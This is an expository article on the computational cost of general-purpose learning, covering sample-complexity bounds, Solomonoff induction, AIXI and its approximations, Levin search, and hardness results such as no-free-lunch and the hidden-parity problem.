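# Whether general-purpose learners can run in reasonable time, and what heuristics and mathematical shortcuts contribute

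## Learning, running time and heuristics: the background

Machine learning is the part of computer science that studies programs that work out rules from data instead of following rules written by a person. A learner is a procedure that uses examples or experience to make predictions or choose actions in new cases. A spam filter, for example, takes several thousand messages that people have marked as spam or not spam and produces a rule for sorting new messages. Learners need data and computation, and a long-standing question is whether a single learner could learn almost any kind of task using amounts of both that real computers can handle.

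### Learners and generalisation

A useful learner must generalise, which means doing well on cases that were not in its training data. A learner that only stored its examples would make no mistakes on them but would be useless for anything else. The new cases may come from the same source as the training data, like next week's mail to the same office, or from a different one, like mail in another language. Most mathematical guarantees cover only new cases from the same source. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, regards this restriction as the most serious weakness of the standard theory. The theory fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a physicist who predicts something different in kind from anything yet observed.

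The gap can be wide even on a simple task. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (the neural network design used in current language models) to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and write out every intermediate step. The training data included only expressions whose written working fit within 595 tokens, the word-like pieces of text that the network reads and writes. On new expressions within that limit, the network got at least 99.6% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 79% when the working was up to 25% longer than the limit, and to 24.5% when it was 25% to 50% longer. At two and a half to three times the limit, accuracy was about 6%, no better than picking a digit at random.

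A narrow system is a program built or trained for one kind of task, such as a chess engine. A general learner is a single procedure that can learn many unrelated kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each. The common phrase "general-purpose AI" instead refers to models that can perform a wide range of tasks, as opposed to systems limited to one function, according to CADE's news item *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The phrase describes what a finished model can do and leaves open what it could still learn. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, find the same split among published definitions of artificial general intelligence, some of which require a system that can do tasks out of the box and others one that can learn to do them.

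No learner, narrow or general, can learn from data alone. Suppose each case consists of 20 yes-or-no features, which makes 1,048,576 possible cases. Whatever labels the learner has seen, every labelling of the remaining cases is consistent with them. A learner with no preference among those labellings could only guess, and it would have to see about 98% of all the cases to bring its overall error down to 1%. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The bias may be a preference for short rules, a restriction to rules of a certain shape, or a limit on what the learner can read. Yang and colleagues trained a second copy of their network that could read only the current subproblem, and it still scored 92.4% at three to five times the training limit. That bias suited arithmetic, where the value of a bracket depends only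 on what is inside it, but it would hurt performance on a task where the surroundings matter.

### Running time

Computer scientists measure a method's running time by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, usually written n. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so numbers ten times as long take about a hundred times as many steps. A method runs in exponential time if adding one to n multiplies the number of steps by a constant factor, as with 2ⁿ.

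Suppose that the solution to a problem is a string of 100 bits (zeros and ones) and that the only way to find it is to try every possible string. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them a second would need 1.27 × 10¹² seconds, which is about 40,000 years. In the same time, a machine ten times as fast could search strings only three bits longer. Aaronson remarks that for strings of 1,000 bits, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer has checked them all.

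"Reasonable time" usually means polynomial time, with constants small enough for real machines. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but experts believe that every method needs time growing faster than any fixed power of the input size n. Aaronson concedes that this convention is flawed, since it counts a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as polynomial, though it is far too slow to use, and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps as exponential, though it is fast for most purposes. He defends the convention because such methods rarely arise in practice.

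Running time also depends on the input. Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, splits the list around one item and then sorts each part the same way. On a million items in random order, it makes roughly 25 million comparisons. If the items are already in order and the method always splits around the first one, it makes about 500 billion. A method's worst case is the hardest input it could be given, and its average case covers the inputs it is typically given. Many proofs that a problem is hard concern the worst case, so some methods may still do well in practice. Aaronson only partly accepts this, because modern cryptography depends on problems that are also hard on average, and because it is hard to define which inputs "normally arise".

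### Examples against computation

A learner needs both examples and enough computation to turn them into a rule. The amounts required can differ enormously, and most of the dispute over general learning is about this difference.

Let H be the set of rules that the learner will consider, its hypothesis class, and |H| the number of rules in it. Assume that one of them is correct, that the examples arrive independently from one source, and that the new cases will come from that source too. Write ε for the error rate that the user will accept on new cases, and δ for the acceptable chance that the whole procedure fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε, provided that

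m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Aaronson credits this finite-class bound to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who founded the theory in 1984. In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains at most |H| bad rules, the chance that any of them fits all the data is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

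Let H be the set of all programs exactly 1,000 bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 693. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. For an error of 1%, the bound is therefore (693 + 3)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples, which is a modest data set. But finding the right program by checking each one means 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials.

| Program length in bits | Examples for 1% error, 95% confidence | Programs to check | Time at 10¹⁸ checks a second |
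|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1,024 | far less than a second |
| 100 | about 7,200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 1,000 | about 70,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁷⁵ years |
| 2,000 | about 139,000 | 1.1 × 10⁶⁰² | 4 × 10⁵⁷⁶ years |

Doubling the length of the program doubles the data needed and squares the length of the search. Yang and colleagues make the same point by comparing two classes of rules, one a million times larger than the other. The logarithm of the larger class's size is only about 20 bits greater. At 1% error, that adds some 1,400 examples, while the search becomes a million times as long.

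It is not cheap without limit. If H contains every possible labelling of the 1,048,576 cases above, the bound rises to 73 million examples, about 70 times as many as there are cases. A ceiling of 1,000 bits excludes nearly all of those labellings, so it is itself a strong inductive bias, though a much looser one than any engineer would build into a spam filter. (Universal learners, which admit programs of every length, weight the shorter ones more heavily.)

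The bound does not specify how to find a rule that fits the data, and some methods are much faster than the obvious one of trying every candidate. Suppose that a machine part passes inspection when each of 20 measurements lies within some range, and that every measurement has 1,000 possible values. There are about 10¹¹⁴ ways to set the 20 ranges. A learner can instead take the parts that passed, find the smallest and largest value of each measurement, and use those as its ranges. These ranges always fit the data, because the true ranges are at least as wide. The bound requires about 27,000 examples, and finding the extremes takes about a million comparisons, which a computer can do in well under a second.

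Extra data can sometimes make learning faster as well. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer describe learners that replace a class of rules that is hard to search with a larger class that is easy to search. The larger class increases the risk of fitting the data by accident, but additional examples reduce that risk.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the input is a string of 100 bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones in ten secret positions is odd or even. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. A neural network trained on 100,000 examples fitted them all but scored 50.7% on new strings, where guessing gives 50%. The experimenters also gave 100 examples to GPT-5-Thinking, a language model that could run code, and asked for up to five candidate programs. They rejected any program that didn't finish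 in time and kept the one that did best on a further 100 examples. It scored 100% on new strings.

Those 200 examples do not include the enormous body of text from which the model had already learned, so part of the saving in data comes from that earlier training. Prior knowledge was not enough on its own, since the same model scored 50.4% without the ability to run code. When the label came from SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to look random, the method with code did no better than chance.

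### Heuristics, mathematical shortcuts and superficial cues

A heuristic is a quick rule that gives good answers in many cases but is not guaranteed to do so in all of them. For example, a driver with 30 towns to visit might always go next to the nearest town not yet visited. The route takes a moment to work out and is usually tolerable, but on some maps it is bad. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, notes that much of computing relies on heuristics, including the analysis of programs, combinatorial optimisation (the search for the best of a vast number of possible arrangements) and machine learning itself. He considers their use principled when people can define exactly what they want and have some reason to believe that no method will deliver it in every case.

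A mathematical shortcut is an exact method that reaches the same answer as a long computation in far fewer steps. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one takes 99 additions. The formula n(n+1)/2 gives 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 in three operations, and it takes no more for the numbers up to a billion. Unlike the driver's rule, the formula is provably always right. The learner in the inspection example also used a shortcut, skipping the search because the problem's form made it unnecessary.

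A superficial cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Yang and colleagues give an example with networks of dots and lines. In every positive training case, the dots form one ring with two marked dots exactly opposite each other, and in every negative case, they form two separate rings with one marked dot on each. The intended rule is "opposite each other on a ring", but the simpler rule "joined by some path" also fits all the training data. The simpler rule gives the wrong answer when the marked dots are side by side on one ring. Machine-learning papers often call such a rule a "shortcut", but it is unrelated to mathematical shortcuts.

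A rule of any of these kinds may score close to 100% on test cases drawn from the same source as the training cases. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to test on cases from a different source or look inside the learner.

### Three answers

One view is that general-purpose learning is out of reach and only narrow tools are realistic. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, call generality "intractable". They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none left for each. In their view, humans are no counterexample, because people are good only at what evolution required of them. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal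 intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. That reply doesn't settle whether general learning can be done in a reasonable time. The energy argument is also incomplete, because it assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues still want systems that adapt quickly to any important task, and object only to unlimited generality.

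Others hold that general learning is practical because the world has structure. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats another on average over all possible problems. That average weights every problem equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern. But *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if simpler problems are more common, some methods do better than others overall, though possibly by a small margin. This advantage is in accuracy, and whether a fast method can achieve it is a separate question.

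The remaining answer is that working systems only approximate general learning, using many crude heuristics. The history of the field lends this some support, since Valiant describes today's language-model techniques as the winners of a decades-long competition between heuristic learning methods. But a heuristic learning method may still arrive at an exact rule. When Singhal and colleagues gave GPT-5-Thinking 100 labelled numbers of 100 digits each, the model began with crude tests on the last digit and the sum of the digits. It then moved on to remainders after division and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a fast primality test whose chance of error a user can make as small as desired. The final program labelled every number correctly.

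## Theory of ideal general learners and what they cost

A learner that searches only programs of up to 1,000 bits will never find a rule that takes 1,001. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff removed this limit by including programs of every length and giving longer ones less weight. His is the best-known exact definition of a general learner, but no computer can run it. Leonid Levin, Marcus Hutter and others later designed related methods that a computer can run in principle, each with different trade-offs.

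### Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x. A universal computer is one that can run any program. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s, as Bédard (2025) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. The string "01" repeated 32 times has a short program, while a string of 64 coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

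Solomonoff used program length to decide how plausible a string is before any evidence comes in. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines this universal prior as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where l(p) is the length of p in bits. M(x) is also the chance that a universal computer would print something beginning with x if its program came from coin flips. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next bit, the learner divides one value of the prior by another:

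probability that the next bit is 1, given x = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever, and the other is 16 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only ones. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁶, a ratio of 64 to 1, so the learner assigns a probability of 64/65, or about 98%, to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 1, only the longer program still fits, so it gets all the weight.

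This rule learns quickly if speed means the amount of data. Let μ be the true source of the data, which may involve chance, and assume only that some program can compute its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the true probability of each possible outcome and the learner's probability for it, square the differences and add them up. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, adapt a proof of Hutter's that the expected total over all steps, however many there are, satisfies

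total squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 693, the same figure that 1,000-bit programs contributed to the finite-class bound. Each prediction that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the total, so on average the learner makes fewer than 2,800 of them, even if the data never end.

This is because the universal prior is a weighted average that includes the true source. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the argument for a penalty equal to −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the actual outcome. If the source has weight w in the average, the average gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the source gives it. Its total penalty therefore exceeds the source's by at most −log₂ w. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the excess is at most 1,000 bits, however many predictions the learner makes.

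Unlike the finite-class bound, this result allows examples to depend on each other and their source to change gradually or suddenly, provided some program describes how the source changes. This answers much of Aaronson's objection to the standard theory.

The sum is hard to compute because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. A computer can add up the programs that have produced x so far, and this running total rises towards M(x), but the computer cannot determine how far below M(x) the total still is. Predictions are even harder to estimate because each is a ratio of two such totals. As Sterkenburg explains, the estimates eventually settle on the right value, but a later estimate may be less accurate than an earlier one.

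An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that a cleverer method of calculation would not help. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program runs the predictor to get its probabilities for the next bit, then outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%. Hence no computable learner can eventually learn every computable sequence. Because generating this sequence involves running the predictor at every step, a learner could still succeed on all sequences that take much less computation to generate than its own predictions.

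### AIXI: the same idea for an agent that acts

A predictor only watches. An agent also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined Solomonoff's prior with decision theory to define an ideal agent, AIXI. In each cycle t the agent takes an action a and receives x, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Looking m cycles ahead, AIXI chooses

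aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−l(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions taken, would produce the agent's whole history followed by a particular future, and it weights that future by the lengths of those programs. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the world might do and pick the best action at each turn.

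Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, assuming the environment is computable. He also sees AIXI as a definition of a problem that nobody had properly stated. He points out that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because no one has written down exactly what driving well is.

AIXI uses the uncomputable prior and must also search over possible futures. With 4 actions and 16 observations, each cycle has 64 possible combinations, so looking 8 cycles ahead means evaluating 64⁸ futures, about 280 trillion, even if rewards are left out. Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour rather than an algorithm.

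### Levin search

Some problems come with a verifier, a procedure that can check any proposed answer. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives the examples of writing code that must pass a set of tests and proving a theorem when a proof checker is available. In 1973, Levin described a universal method for such problems that always finishes if a solution exists.

Hutter introduces Levin search with an example of two algorithms. Someone who does not know which is faster on a given problem can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all programs at once. There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot have equal shares of the time. Instead, a program of length l gets a fraction 2^(−l).

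These shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, a rule known as Kraft's inequality. For example, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly 1. Bédard proves the inequality by assigning each code of length l an interval of length 2^(−l) between 0 and 1 and showing that the intervals do not overlap.

*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the search as a loop that starts with a time limit T of one step. Each program of length l gets up to 2^(−l) × T steps to run and have its answer checked. If no answer passes, T is doubled and the loop repeats.

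Let A be any program that solves the problem, l(A) its length in bits, and T_A(x) the time it takes on a particular case x, including the check. The universal solver's time, T_U(x), then satisfies

T_U(x) ≤ 2^(l(A)) × T_A(x)

Suppose the best solver runs in one millisecond. If the solver is 20 bits long, the bound is 2²⁰ milliseconds, or about 17 minutes. Useful programs are usually far longer than 100 bits, which is about twelve characters of text, but even at 100 bits the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ milliseconds, or 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

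The factor by which Levin search is slower than a given program depends on the program, not on the problem instance, so if any polynomial-time program solves a checkable problem, Levin search also solves it in polynomial time. If polynomial time counts as reasonable, as it usually does, a universal solver with a reasonable running time has existed for half a century. It is ruled out only by the requirement that the constants be small enough for real machines. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber compares this to the last-place sprinter in the Olympic 100 metres, who is also only a constant factor slower than the winner, and adds that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe.

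Achille and Soatto show that guessing does not reduce the expected work of finding a string of n bits when only trial and error works. A machine can guess the first k bits at random and try all possibilities for the rest, which shortens each run to 2^(n−k) steps. But only one run in 2^k makes the right guess, so the expected work is still about 2ⁿ steps. They also show why time limits matter. If a machine draws programs at random from a prior that includes all of them and lets each one finish, its expected running time is infinite even when it skips every program that never stops, because a few very slow programs dominate the average.

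Solomonoff proposed reducing l(A) for useful programs by using solutions to earlier problems to shorten their codes. A more basic limit is that Levin search needs a verifier. For example, no verifier can check in advance whether a spam filter will classify next week's mail correctly.

### Cheaper versions and what they give up

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI that considers only agents whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most time t to choose an action. Because a program could overestimate the reward its plan will bring, AIXItl accepts only estimates backed by a formal proof. Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as good, in his formal sense, as every agent within the two limits, but this guarantee does not cover longer or slower agents. Its computation time is of the order of t × 2^l, which still grows exponentially with l. With t at one millisecond and l at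 100 bits, choosing a single action would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, the same figure as before.

Hutter went on to attack the multiplier itself. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, cites AIXItl as a precursor and describes a method for any problem with an exact specification, whether or not its answers are easy to check. The method runs three processes side by side:

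- One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible formal proofs. It looks for proofs that some program p meets the specification and never takes longer than some bound t_p.
- Another, also with 10%, works out those bounds for the case in hand.
- The third, with the remaining 80%, runs whichever program currently has the lowest bound, and restarts with twice the time whenever it runs out.

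For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to work out t_p(x)) + c_p

Hutter's algorithm reduces the multiplier on the running time from 2^(l(A)) to 5. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps by the school method and on the order of n^2.81 by a faster known method. If a still faster method, on the order of n² log n, exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered it yet.

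The exponential is now in the constants. The term c_p is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a 1,000-bit proof, which would fit in two lines of type, c_p exceeds 10³⁰² steps even without the factor L². Hutter calls the constants "tremendous". The method also excludes every program that works but has no proof, and he states that it does not help at all with poorly specified problems. That rules out most learning, since people use a learner when they cannot write down the rule they want.

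The universal prior gives a short program the same weight whether it runs for a second or a billion years. Schmidhuber proposed a different prior, the speed prior, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly. Hutter relates it to Levin's measure of complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that doubling the time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program. Schmidhuber postulates that all the data that no method can compute within time t have a combined probability of at most some constant divided by t. A computer can then calculate predictions to any chosen accuracy, but not necessarily quickly.

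The postulate is a strong claim about the world. It suits data produced by a deterministic machine with limited resources, and Schmidhuber takes seriously the possibility that the universe is such data. From this he predicts, for example, that the apparently random decay of neutrons follows a fast hidden algorithm and that large-scale quantum computing will not work well. Solomonoff's assumption was weaker, since it allowed real chance as long as the probabilities were computable.

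Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, adapted Levin search to learning from examples. Nobody can verify a prediction rule outright, but anyone can estimate its error on examples held back for the purpose. Given n examples, his learner takes the first log n programs in a list of all programs and runs each as a learning method on 99% of the data, within a time limit such as n² steps. It tests the resulting rules on the other 1% and keeps the best. If some other method within the time limit has an error of G(n) after n examples, then for large enough n this learner's error is at most

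G(0.99n) + 15 √(log log n / n)

The slowdown is tiny because log n is small. Nakkiran points out that, with enough data, the list will include the exact weights of the language model GPT-3 adjusted to the task, and any non-quantum learning method invented in 2035.

Nakkiran's learner avoids the long running time that Levin search needs to be general, but it requires impossible amounts of data. It considers the k-th program in its list only when the number of examples exceeds about exp(k), so a billion examples let it consider only the first 20 programs. A 20-bit program is at around the millionth place, and reaching it would take a number of examples with more than 400,000 digits. By the finite-class bound, about 1,700 examples are enough to pick out a 20-bit rule with 1% error if the learner has time to check all million candidates.

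Nakkiran's result shows that the "no free lunch" theorems are weaker than they sound. They establish that, for any learner and any fixed number of examples, the learner does badly on some source of data. Nakkiran instead fixes the source first and then lets the number of examples grow. He also compares his learner only with methods that a computer can run. Under these conditions, his learner matches all the others in the long run, though he describes it as a theoretical curiosity.

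### MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation that runs

The earliest practical agent derived directly from AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues built by replacing both of its impossible parts.

For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with the set of prediction suffix trees. Such a tree looks at the last few bits of the agent's history and gives a probability for the next bit, and it may look further back in some situations than in others. The agent averages over every tree up to a maximum depth D and gives larger trees less weight, in imitation of the universal prior. There are about 210 billion trees of depth 6 or less, and the experiments allowed depths of up to 96. A method named context tree weighting nevertheless computes the average exactly, in about D steps per bit. At each point in the tree it needs only one line of arithmetic:

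P = ½ × P(stop here) + ½ × P(branch 0) × P(branch 1)

"Stop here" means predicting from counts of what followed this context before. The two branches stand for looking one bit further back and finding a 0 or a 1. The formula is a mathematical shortcut in the strict sense, because the trees share parts and it can handle them all together.

The agent plans heuristically, sampling hundreds or thousands of possible futures from its learned model rather than weighing every one. It takes more samples for actions that look promising. The estimates approach the true values as the number of samples grows, but their accuracy isn't guaranteed when that number is limited. The agent also occasionally tries random actions, at rates the experimenters set for each task.

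Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. In "Tiger", for instance, the agent faces two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other. It may listen before opening a door, but what it hears is right only 85% of the time. Eight of the tasks have a known best strategy, and on these the agent reached optimal or nearly optimal play:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
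|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The ninth task was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter paper on an earlier version of the agent, reports that this version learned several important ideas of the game but did not play perfectly. Across the tasks, the later version matched or beat two other general-purpose agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Even the earlier version played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ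 was still not playing optimally after 100 million.

A single procedure learned nine different tasks, taking seconds per decision on a 2010 server, although the experimenters chose the memory depth and planning distance for each task. It lost most of the ideal learner's generality, because a suffix tree can use a distant bit only by branching on all the bits in between. On the task of Singhal and colleagues, which has ten secret positions among 100 bits, the tree could need a separate count for almost every combination of the 100 bits, although a few lines of code can express the rule. Veness and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

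### Is a universal prior universal?

Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal behind this work is coherent. He argues that a universal predictor should learn every computable pattern and should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it as a method. Putnam's argument shows that no predictor can meet both requirements. Solomonoff's meets only the first. A computer can approximate it, but anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which will fail to learn some computable pattern.

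His other main objection concerns the choice of universal computer, which determines how long each program is. A computer could have a one-bit instruction that prints 010101 and then only ones, with every other program one bit longer than before. After seeing 010101, a learner using this computer would confidently predict a 1, whereas the earlier learner predicted a 0. The choice also affects running time. If the language includes the 100-bit solver as a one-bit instruction, Levin search takes 2 milliseconds instead of 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The designer of the language can therefore supply the inductive bias that the theory was supposed to do without.

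Advocates had answered this objection long before Sterkenburg's chapter. By the invariance theorem, switching from one universal computer to another changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by at most a constant, because each can run a program that imitates the other. Hutter concludes that the measure is nearly independent of the choice of computer, and he considers it fair to say that sequence prediction has "a universally optimal solution". If the imitating program is 300 bits long, the limit on total squared error rises by at most 300 × ln 2, or about 208. That increase is negligible over a billion predictions, but it can make the guarantee worthless over the first two hundred. The advocates are right about the long run, but a practical learner always has a limited amount of data, and Sterkenburg's objection holds for any such amount.

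Solomonoff also defended his theory as a "gold standard" for real systems to approach. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to other principles in statistics and decision theory that define the best behaviour given unlimited computation and so guide the design of practical methods. Researchers can approach the standard by limiting the number of computation steps or by training neural networks to imitate a universal predictor. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and step limit. The advice to approach the standard then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and it doesn't identify which approximations will perform better in the near term.

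He is equally sceptical about simplicity. The proof that Solomonoff's predictor eventually succeeds requires only that every hypothesis has some weight, not that simpler ones have more. That is true, but the weights still affect how soon the predictor succeeds, since the extra penalty can be as large as −log₂ w when the true hypothesis has weight w. With infinitely many hypotheses, most must have tiny weights. MC-AIXI-CTW did well on its nine tasks because the hypotheses it favoured, small trees over recent events, happened to suit them.

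## Proofs that learning in general is intractable

The universal learners described so far cannot be computed, run far too slowly or need impossible amounts of data. That could be because nobody has found a better one. Hardness proofs address this possibility by showing that no method of a certain kind can quickly learn a certain class of rules. Nearly all of these proofs assume that some other well-studied problem has no fast solution.

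### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, on which Goldfeder and colleagues rely, needs no such assumption and does not concern running time. David Wolpert proved that all learning methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely (summarised in Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Impossibility Results in AI*).

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs. If a learner has seen the labels of five, the other three can be labeled in eight ways. If all eight ways are equally likely, each unseen label is "yes" in four of them and "no" in the other four, so any prediction is right half the time. A careful statistical method gets 1.5 of the three labels right on average, and so does a method that always answers "no".

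Treating all labellings as equally likely means assuming that a coin flip decides every label. With 20 features, a plain list of all the labels takes 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ has a program more than 100 bits shorter than the list, because there are too few short programs. Unlimited computing power would not help predict the rest. Guerzhoy (2024) notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a good model nevertheless exists for any particular computable function. The theorem confirms the need for an inductive bias, but it does not show that a useful bias must be narrow or slow to apply.

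### PAC learning and the hidden-subset problem

Valiant's 1984 framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, leaves out the patternless problems by fixing a class of rules in advance, and it adds a limit on running time. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the standard definition. A learner PAC learns a class C if, for every rule in C, every source of inputs and every choice of ε and δ, it turns random labelled examples into a rule h such that

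probability that h errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs ≥ 1 − δ

The learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input length n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Proper learning requires h to belong to C, while improper learning allows h to be any rule that a computer can evaluate quickly. The finite-class bound implies that a fast procedure that always finds a reasonably short rule fitting the examples is an efficient PAC learner.

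One problem illustrates most of the results. It extends the task of Singhal and colleagues, in which the label is 1 if the number of ones in ten secret positions is odd and 0 if it is even. Here the input is n random bits and the secret set of positions can be any size, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets.

The learner needs very little data. A wrong subset gives the right label on exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. With n = 100, the chance that any wrong subset still fits after 110 examples is below 1 in 1,000. But trying the subsets one by one takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ trials.

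A mathematical shortcut, Gaussian elimination, avoids the trials. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 if the corresponding position belongs to the subset and 0 if not, and do all arithmetic by odd and even, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Three examples then give three equations:

- Input 110 with label 1 means s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- Input 011 with label 1 means s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- Input 111 with label 0 means s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the equations for 110 and 111 cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the subset is positions 1 and 3. For n positions the method takes about n³ steps, or a million for n = 100.

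### Statistical queries and gradient descent

Many learning methods rely on averages, such as the share of cases in which bit 3 and the label are both 1, and never combine individual examples in this way. Michael Kearns formalised them as statistical-query learners, which can request any average but receive it only to within some margin of error. He proved, without any unproven assumption, that no such learner can solve the hidden-subset problem efficiently.

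The labels from any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Therefore, if the margin of error is τ, at most 1/τ² subsets can move a single average by more than τ from the value it would have with random labels. With τ = 0.001, one query can test at most a million subsets. For n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so a learner may need about 10²⁴ queries.

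The bound matters because it covers some forms of gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. At each step, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that Kearns's bound applies when each step averages over the full data. Most training instead uses a small batch of examples at each step, and the bound extends to that method only under limits on the batch size and on the numerical precision of the gradients. The limits are needed because a very precise gradient from one or two examples can reveal the examples themselves, which gives the learner more than averages to work from.

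A network of size proportional to n can represent the right rule, but gradient descent cannot find it efficiently. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, a simpler relative of neural networks that can also represent every hidden-subset rule. They proved that from any imperfect setting of the weights, some continuous path leads to a lower error without the error ever rising. Training these networks therefore need not get trapped in a poor local minimum, where every way out raises the error. The difficulty is that the error is nearly flat around a half-learned solution, where a move of length r lowers it by at most an amount on the order of r^(n/2). For n = 100 and r = 0.1, that is about 10⁻⁵⁰.

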